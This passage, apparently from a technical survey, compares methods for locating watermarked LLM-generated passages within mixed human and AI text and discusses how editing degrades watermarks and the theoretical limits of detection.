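Bonnerjee and colleagues compared these methods on texts from six language models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of news articles and had it write the rest with the watermark on only in certain passages, so the unmarked text also came from the model, not from people. The first four rows of the table give the range of IoU over the six models, and the last two give the IoU for one small model.

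| Marked passages | WISER | AOL | Li and colleagues | WaterSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, five of 100 to 300 tokens in 2,500 | 0.938–0.971 | 0.649–0.874 | 0.378–0.457 | 0.469–0.515 |
| KGW, same layout | 0.874–0.920 | 0.000 | 0.402–0.462 | 0.491–0.517 |
| Gumbel, five of 60 tokens in 1,000 | 0.860–0.915 | 0.386–0.715 | 0.397–0.466 | 0.624–0.681 |
| KGW, same layout | 0.623–0.781 | 0.000 | 0.366–0.413 | 0.634–0.708 |
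| KGW, one of 100 tokens in 500, δ = 2 | 0.794 | not tested | 0.639 | 0.878 |
| KGW, one of 400 tokens in 500, δ = 1 | 0.745 | not tested | 0.172 | 0.268 |

WISER's lead is largest when a text contains several long watermarked passages. In the first row, it came within 0.01 of a search that was given the number of passages in advance. At least 99% of the intervals it reported there overlapped a real passage, compared with 15 to 54% for AOL. AOL found most of the passages but also flagged many short fragments elsewhere.

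AOL's zeros for KGW are hard to believe. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests, AOL reached an IoU of about 0.6 on KGW, and Wang and colleagues later got a similar figure with only a fifth of the tokens scored. Bonnerjee and colleagues describe AOL as testing each token against a p-value cut-off, whereas Zhao and colleagues compare the estimated score with a threshold. A cut-off that suits Gumbel scores may be impossible to reach with KGW scores, which never exceed 1. The zeros probably reflect this choice of cut-off, and the Gumbel rows are a fairer comparison.

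WaterSeeker did better than WISER on the single short KGW passage, and on two of the six models when five short KGW passages lay close together. The results only partly support the objection about lucky tokens. In the 2,500-token Gumbel texts, 15 to 19% of the intervals WaterSeeker reported touched no real passage, but it reported almost no such intervals in the shorter Gumbel texts. Its low IoU in the shorter texts must come mainly from missing parts of the passages or misplacing their edges.

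### Limiting the share of false flags

None of these methods limits how much of the flagged text is unmarked, but BELL, the method of Wang and colleagues, does. It divides the document into blocks, decides which to flag, and bounds the token-weighted false discovery rate, which counts every token in a wrongly flagged block as a false flag.

BELL measures the evidence for each block with an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the block is unmarked. It works like the money held by a bettor who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets that the block is marked. For KGW with half the vocabulary green, each green token could multiply this amount by 1.4 and each red token by 0.6. In human text, green and red are equally likely, so the expected amount stays at 1. In text that is 70% green, the amount typically passes 200 after about 64 tokens. An unmarked block has at most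 a 1 in 200 chance of ending at 200 or more.

To choose the blocks, BELL ranks them by e-value. Let N be the number of tokens in the document and C the number in the top i blocks together. BELL takes the largest i for which the i-th e-value is at least

N / (αC)

and flags those i blocks, where α is the chosen limit on the false discovery rate. At α = 0.05, a single 300-token block in a 3,000-token document needs an e-value of 3,000 / (0.05 × 300) = 200. If two such blocks have strong evidence, each needs only 100.

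To prove this, suppose BELL flags R tokens in total. Each flagged block then has an e-value of at least N/(αR). A wrongly flagged block of L tokens makes up L/R of the flagged text, which is therefore at most αL/N times the block's e-value. Each unmarked block's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so summing over these blocks gives an expected share of wrongly flagged text of at most α. This holds however the blocks depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

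The bound also applies to documents written entirely by humans. Any flag in such a document is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of flagging anything. At α = 0.05, a university that checked 1,000 human-written essays could still expect up to 50 with a flagged block. Lowering α to 0.01 would reduce that limit to 10, but a lone 300-token block in 3,000 tokens would then need an e-value of 1,000 to be flagged.

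All this requires valid e-values, which means that each new factor must have an expected value of at most 1 for an unmarked block, given everything seen so far. BELL handles repetition by giving a factor of 1 to any token whose keyed random numbers have already been used. The definition of an unmarked block is a bigger difficulty. The standard factors assume that it contains no marked tokens, but in their experiments Wang and colleagues counted a block as unmarked if no more than 60% of its tokens were marked.

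With the betting factors above, a marked token that is green 70% of the time has an expected factor of 1.16. A block with 60 marked tokens and 40 human ones counts as unmarked, but its expected e-value would be more than 7,000. The bound holds in this setting only if the e-values for such blocks are corrected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and outline a correction.

### Searching with few queries

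BELL was designed for detectors that take a lot of computation per token, so it tries to score as few tokens as possible. It first samples at least four tokens from every block. It then concentrates on high-scoring blocks, their neighbours, and blocks that need only a few more tokens to reach the threshold, but regularly returns to the least-sampled blocks. Choosing tokens in response to earlier results does not invalidate the e-values, because each factor only has to be fair when BELL draws it. BELL uses evidence from neighbouring blocks to guide the search, but not to calculate a block's own e-value.

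Wang and colleagues tested BELL on 4,096-token documents divided into 40 blocks. Each document contained five generated passages of 160 to 240 tokens. Two passages were watermarked throughout, two for three-quarters of their length and one for half. One test used Mistral-7B, Wikipedia text and a watermark by Hu and colleagues that reweights the model's probabilities without changing them on average. In that test, BELL reached 90% recall after scoring 23% of the tokens, while WaterSeeker had to score about 90% of the tokens to reach the same recall.

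The comparison favours BELL in one respect. WaterSeeker, WinMax and AOL normally score every token, and Wang and colleagues wrote the versions that work with fewer. The results therefore show how well those adaptations work with a limited number of scores, not how well the original methods work with all of them. For KGW, Gumbel and SynthID-Text, a verifier who has the key can compute scores with little work, and so seldom has a reason to skip most of the tokens.

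The recall figures also appear to count whole blocks. BELL's block boundaries don't line up with the passages, so flagging only blocks that are more than 60% marked would miss many marked tokens at the edges. A recall of 90% is plausible only if those tokens don't count as misses. BELL's IoU therefore measures whether BELL picked the right blocks, and can't be compared with WISER's figures, which include errors at the edges of passages.

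The measured false discovery rate was between 0.8 and 2.1% for BELL and between 2.1 and 4.1% for the other three methods, which have no such guarantee. All four stayed below the 5% limit on these documents.

This comparison is also the only one to include SynthID-Text-type watermarks, the kind Gemini and Claude use. With a fifth of the tokens scored, on web text from the model Qwen2.5-7B, BELL reached an IoU of 0.848, compared with 0.626 for WinMax, 0.565 for WaterSeeker and 0.550 for AOL. Bonnerjee and colleagues tested WISER on KGW, Gumbel and two other schemes, but not on SynthID-Text.

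## What editing, removal and mathematical limits do to localization

The results so far come from text that nobody changed after the model wrote it. People often trim sentences, swap words or ask a second AI system to rephrase the whole passage. Each change can destroy the watermark on some tokens, breaking a solid marked passage into marked tokens scattered among unmarked ones.

### Edited and rewritten passages

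Zhao and colleagues randomly swapped 20% of the words, randomly deleted 20%, or had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the marked passage. The detection rates below are for the strictest threshold they used.

| Change | Watermark | IoU of AOL | Documents found by GCD | Documents found by whole-document test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% deleted | KGW | 0.269 | 64.5% | 31.0% |
| 20% deleted | Unigram | 0.475 | 63.0% | 0.0% |
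| 20% deleted | Gumbel | 0.613 | 75.0% | 25.5% |
| 20% swapped | KGW | 0.095 | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| 20% swapped | Unigram | 0.472 | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| 20% swapped | Gumbel | 0.325 | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| Rewritten | KGW | 0.032 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Rewritten | Unigram | 0.218 | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten | Gumbel | 0.090 | 7.5% | 2.0% |

On unedited text, AOL's IoU was between 0.571 and 0.862. Zhao and colleagues call its localization results on edited text "satisfactory", which is hard to accept for most of them. Flagging every token in a 3,000-token document with a 300-token watermarked passage gives an IoU of 0.1. AOL scored below that on rewritten KGW text, rewritten Gumbel text and swapped KGW text.

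The rewritten passages are a slightly unfair test of AOL. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the new words without the key, so most of them carry no mark for AOL to find, yet Zhao and colleagues presumably still counted the whole passage as marked. But a teacher or editor using AOL to look for the AI-written paragraph could still miss it.

GCD also lost its advantage on rewritten KGW text. At the strictest threshold, it tied with the whole-document test at 5% of documents found. At the two looser thresholds, it found 10.0% and 16.5%, while the whole-document test found 19.5% and 33.5%. Even GCD's 5% may be mostly false alarms, because it had flagged 3.3 to 6.8% of purely human documents in the main KGW tests.

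The likely reason is that searching for the best block requires a higher detection threshold. At a document-level false positive rate of 1%, the whole-document test needs a z-score of 2.3 in a 3,000-token document, while GCD needs about 3.9 in its best block. The example passage from earlier, with 300 tokens and 70% green, gives 2.2 in the whole document and 5.3 in the best block, so GCD detects it easily and the whole-document test just misses it. If editing halves the surplus of green tokens, the scores fall to 1.1 and 2.7. Both are then about 1.2 below their thresholds, so GCD no longer has an advantage.

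### Why hashing makes edits more damaging

Under KGW and Gumbel, a token's score also depends on the tokens before it, so changing one word spoils the score of that word and of the next few. If the scheme uses h preceding tokens and an editor changes a share e of all tokens at random, a token keeps its mark with probability

(1 − e)^(h+1)

With 20% of tokens changed, a watermark that uses one token of context keeps 64% of its signal, and one that uses three keeps 41%. Unigram uses no context (h = 0) and keeps 80%.

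Deletion does less harm than swapping because deleting a word breaks the context of the words after it but leaves no unmarked token behind. Under Unigram, even swapping should do little harm, since a green word stays green in any position. GCD's detection rates on swapped Unigram text are in the same range as on unedited text, but AOL's IoU fell to 0.472, from at least 0.682 without edits, perhaps because some swaps moved words across the edges of the passage.

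Bonnerjee and colleagues tested Gumbel watermarks whose random numbers depended on the five preceding tokens. They substituted synonyms, inserted words or deleted words at 10% or 25% of positions. If all five context tokens must match, only about 53% of tokens keep their mark at the 10% edit rate, and about 18% at the 25% rate.

Light editing lowered WISER's IoU from about 0.95 to 0.65 on text from one small model and 0.83 on text from another. Heavier editing lowered it to 0.35 and 0.49, respectively. WaterSeeker's IoU stayed between 0.25 and 0.28, and AOL's was at or near zero. However, the share of real passages that WISER found dropped from about 99% to between 30% and 38%. An IoU of 0.83 is hard to reconcile with finding fewer than 40% of the passages, unless WISER merged several passages into one.

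### Detection, discovery and classification

How sparse can the surviving marks become before nobody can locate them? *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, by Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, answers this for the Gumbel watermark. The theory separates three goals:

- **Detection** means deciding whether any marks survive in the document, with the chance of either kind of error tending to zero as the text gets longer.
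- **Discovery** means flagging at least one token while the share of false flags tends to zero. This share is the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of all flags.
- **Classification** means that the share of surviving tokens missed also tends to zero.

Three exponents describe how hard the problem is in a text of n tokens. The number of tokens with surviving marks is about n^(1−p), so a larger p means fewer of them. The probability left over for words other than the likeliest one is about n^(−q), so a larger q means more predictable text. The number of unlikely alternatives at each position is about n^α. Leaving aside cases exactly on a boundary:

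| Goal | Possible when |
|---|---|
| Detection | p + q < 1 and 2p + q − α < 1 |
| Discovery | p + q < 1 and p < α |
| Classification | never, for rules that judge each token by its own score |

In a 10,000-token document with α = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the likeliest word has a probability of about 84% at each position, and about 100 unlikely words share the other 16%. With p = 0.3, about 630 marked tokens survive, and discovery is possible. With p = 0.6, about 40 survive, which is enough for detection but not discovery. With p = 0.7, about 16 survive, and even detection is impossible.

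A rough count shows where the condition p < α comes from. A surviving token stands out only if it is an unlikely word, because the model picks such a word only when its random number r is very close to 1. Each unlikely word in the example has a probability of about 0.0016, and the model typically picks it only when r is above about 0.9984. Of the 630 surviving tokens, about 100 are unlikely words, and about 63 of those exceed this level. About 15 unmarked tokens also exceed it by chance, so flagging every token above 0.9984 will be right about four times in five.

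With only 40 surviving watermarked tokens, about 4 exceed the level, along with 16 unmarked ones, and nobody can tell which 4 of the 20 are watermarked. In general, the ratio of unmarked to watermarked tokens above the level is about n^(p−α), which shrinks in longer texts only if p is below α.

Detection needs only a surplus of high scores, wherever they are. But the boundaries describe what happens as n grows without limit, and real documents can be so far from that limit that a watermark detectable in theory may be undetectable in practice. In the 40-token example, the surplus of 4 is about one standard deviation, which is too small to be convincing evidence. The ratio of surplus to noise grows as n^0.05, so doubling it would take a document about a million times as long.

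The assumption that the number of alternatives grows is also an idealisation, since any given model has a fixed vocabulary. Blanchet and colleagues defend it as a description of successive models, noting that Llama's vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens in one generation. If the number of alternatives stays fixed, α is 0 and discovery is impossible.

### SPOT

SPOT, the method Blanchet and colleagues propose, flags every token whose score exceeds a threshold and lets the document determine that threshold. For each candidate threshold, it counts the tokens above it and estimates how many of them are unmarked:

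estimated false share = (1 − surviving share) × expected share of unmarked tokens above the threshold / observed share above the threshold

SPOT then picks the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate below a chosen target. In the example with 630 surviving tokens, about 79 tokens have an r above 0.9984, and unmarked text should account for about 15 of them, so the estimated false share is 19%. Lowering the threshold to 0.99 would raise that share to 47%. With a target of 20%, SPOT would flag roughly the top 79 tokens.

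SPOT doesn't require the values of p, q or α, but it does require an estimate of the surviving share, which a separate method supplies. If that estimate is accurate enough, SPOT achieves discovery wherever discovery is theoretically possible. The theorem assumes that some marks have survived, so it doesn't limit false accusations for a document written entirely by a person.

Blanchet and colleagues compared SPOT with AOL and WISER on 1,000 Gumbel-watermarked texts of 400 tokens from the model OPT-1.3B, with three tokens of context. They tuned each method, aiming for it to flag at most 5% of the unmarked tokens. The watermark is weaker at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1 because temperature controls how random the model's choices are, and at 0.5 the model picks the most likely word far more often.

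| Change | AOL, temp. 1 | WISER, temp. 1 | SPOT, temp. 1 | AOL, temp. 0.5 | WISER, temp. 0.5 | SPOT, temp. 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40% of tokens replaced | 0.020 | 0.142 | 0.320 | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| 10–40% of tokens deleted | 0.019 | 0.135 | 0.344 | 0.021 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Short blocks reordered | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.348 | 0.049 | 0.091 | 0.039 |
| Targeted edits by someone with the key | 0.075 | 0.280 | 0.326 | 0.053 | 0.086 | 0.042 |

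These are IoU values. At temperature 1, SPOT clearly does best. When the editor replaced tokens at random, it found 43% of the surviving tokens, compared with 20% for WISER and 3% for AOL. At temperature 0.5, none of the methods works well. WISER does best on three of the four kinds of change, although its lead on text with deletions is negligible. SPOT does worse there partly because of errors in the estimated share of surviving tokens. When it is given the true share, its IoU on reordered text rises from 0.039 to 0.078.

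The scoring favors SPOT. A token counts as marked only if it and the three tokens before it are unchanged, so every edited word inside an AI-written passage counts as unmarked. WISER would naturally report the whole passage, but the edited words then count against it under the 5% cap. SPOT is therefore better at finding surviving marks, which is a different task from finding the paragraph that an AI system wrote.

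### Why classification fails for single tokens but not for passages

Under WISER's theorem, the errors approach zero as a share of each passage. This doesn't necessarily contradict the impossibility of classification, because the two results depend on different assumptions.

Classifying individual tokens fails because many surviving watermarked tokens look human-written. If the model picked its most likely word, the token's score gives little evidence of a watermark, and if only one word was possible, the score gives none. A rule that catches these tokens must set its threshold so low that it also flags much of the human text. Blanchet and colleagues prove this for rules that classify each token by its score alone, in texts where watermarked and unwatermarked tokens can alternate freely.

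WISER assumes that marks come in long, well-separated passages and adds up the scores of neighbouring tokens, so it can include a forced token when the tokens around it score highly. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that long passages may permit better recovery than their theorem allows. They leave open whether a single method could handle both long passages and scattered surviving marks without advance information about which the text contains.

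### Can any watermark resist removal?

The limits so far concern particular schemes and kinds of editing. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether any scheme could be "strong", meaning that nobody with limited computing power can erase the mark without clearly lowering the quality of the text. They proved that no such scheme exists under two assumptions about the person erasing it:

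- The person can judge how good a text is as an answer to the original request.
- The person can make random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality and that, repeated often enough, lead from any good answer to any other within a reasonable number of steps.

After enough such changes, the text barely depends on the original. It is close to a random draw from the good answers, and the odds in that draw do not depend on the key. A watermark with few false alarms can mark only a small share of the good answers, or its detector would also flag good answers that people wrote. The final text is therefore probably unmarked, even if the key stays secret. It needs only to be as good as the original and may have a different meaning.

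The theorem does not rule out "weak" watermarks, which resist a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edited words. It also applies to short passages, though its assumptions may be harder to meet there, because a paragraph inside a human article has to fit the surrounding text and so has fewer good replacements. But having fewer alternatives also makes the watermark weaker to begin with, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can't watermark an answer at all if it is the only good one.

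Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions and found them weak in practice. Even after hundreds of changes to a text, language models could identify which of two starting texts it came from in all 4,555 tests. The best automatic judge of quality, built on GPT-4o, scored only 77% against human judgements. The watermark disappeared in 26% of attempts on average, and in about 10% once human reviewers had excluded texts whose quality had dropped.

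Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small changes can always turn one good answer into another without producing bad ones along the way. A good story changed gradually into a very different one would have to pass through muddled mixtures of the two, which would fail the quality test.

Their results make the theorem less important in practice but don't refute it. The 26% shows that a text can lose its watermark long before it stops being traceable to its original. The study covered three watermarks, relied on ten volunteers for the final review, and could try only a limited number of changes. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, and GPT-4o is now an old model. In practice, people can remove some watermarks, but not reliably, and doing so often makes the text worse. Even when a watermark survives, it may not be possible to locate,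 because detecting a watermark can take fewer surviving tokens than locating it.

### How much text any detector needs

Another impossibility result applies to detectors whether or not the text is watermarked. It uses the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text, which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. TV ranges from 0, when AI and human text have the same distribution, to 1, when the two sources never produce the same text.

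In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues proved that every detector satisfies

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bound follows from the definition of TV. If a detector flags a share x of human texts, it can flag at most a share x + TV of AI texts, capped at 1. The right-hand side of the bound is the area under that curve for x from 0 to 1. With a TV of 0.2, AUROC is at most 0.68.

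Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, states the same limit as an error rate. If AI and human texts are equally common, the best possible detector misclassifies ½(1 − TV) of them, or 40% when TV is 0.2. No algorithm can lower this rate, because the text does not contain enough information to distinguish the two sources more reliably.

The bound is a serious obstacle for detectors that judge writing style, since models keep getting better at writing like people. It limits watermark detection much less. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the total variation distance between watermarked and human text can be high, which allows an AUROC close to 1. Schnell emphasises another problem for style-based detectors, that there is no single distribution of human writing. Seven such detectors tested in 2023 wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers, partly because their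 wording was predictable. A watermark key avoids this problem because the expected scores of human text are known whoever wrote it, apart from the trouble with repetition.

Short segments still run into the bound. Suppose marked tokens are green 70% of the time, human tokens 50%, and all tokens are independent. A verifier who counts green tokens then faces these limits:

| Tokens in the segment | TV | Lowest possible average error |
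|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 26% |
| 32 | about 0.76 | about 12% |
| 100 | about 0.96 | about 2% |
| 300 | above 0.999 | below 0.1% |

The verifier here already knows which segment to test. Searching for the segment requires even stronger evidence, so a marked sentence of 20 or 30 tokens is too short to locate with a watermark of this strength.

The table also illustrates Chakraborty and colleagues' reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). If the two sources differ at all in a single sample, the TV between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, so detection is always possible with enough text. According to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), the result extends to dependent samples, which matters because neighbouring sentences in a document depend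 on one another.

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results. Sadasivan and colleagues describe how detection changes as the two sources become more similar, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how more evidence helps when some difference remains. But errors are guaranteed to keep shrinking as the text gets longer only under added assumptions about how the sources differ as the text continues.

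Mixed-source text breaks one such assumption, because a longer document need not contain more AI writing. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the argument to machine text that is partly human-like. If m is the machine share, N the number of samples and δ the TV for a single sample, the bound on the chance of error is

exp(−m²δ²N/2)

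If the machine share stays constant, the bound falls as the text gets longer, but a text with a 10% machine share needs 100 times as many samples as pure machine text to reach the same bound. If the AI passage stays the same and only the human text grows, m²N shrinks and the bound rises. For 300 marked tokens with δ = 0.2, treating each token as a sample, the bound is 0.25% for the passage alone, 55% in a 3,000-token text and 90% in an 18,000-token text.
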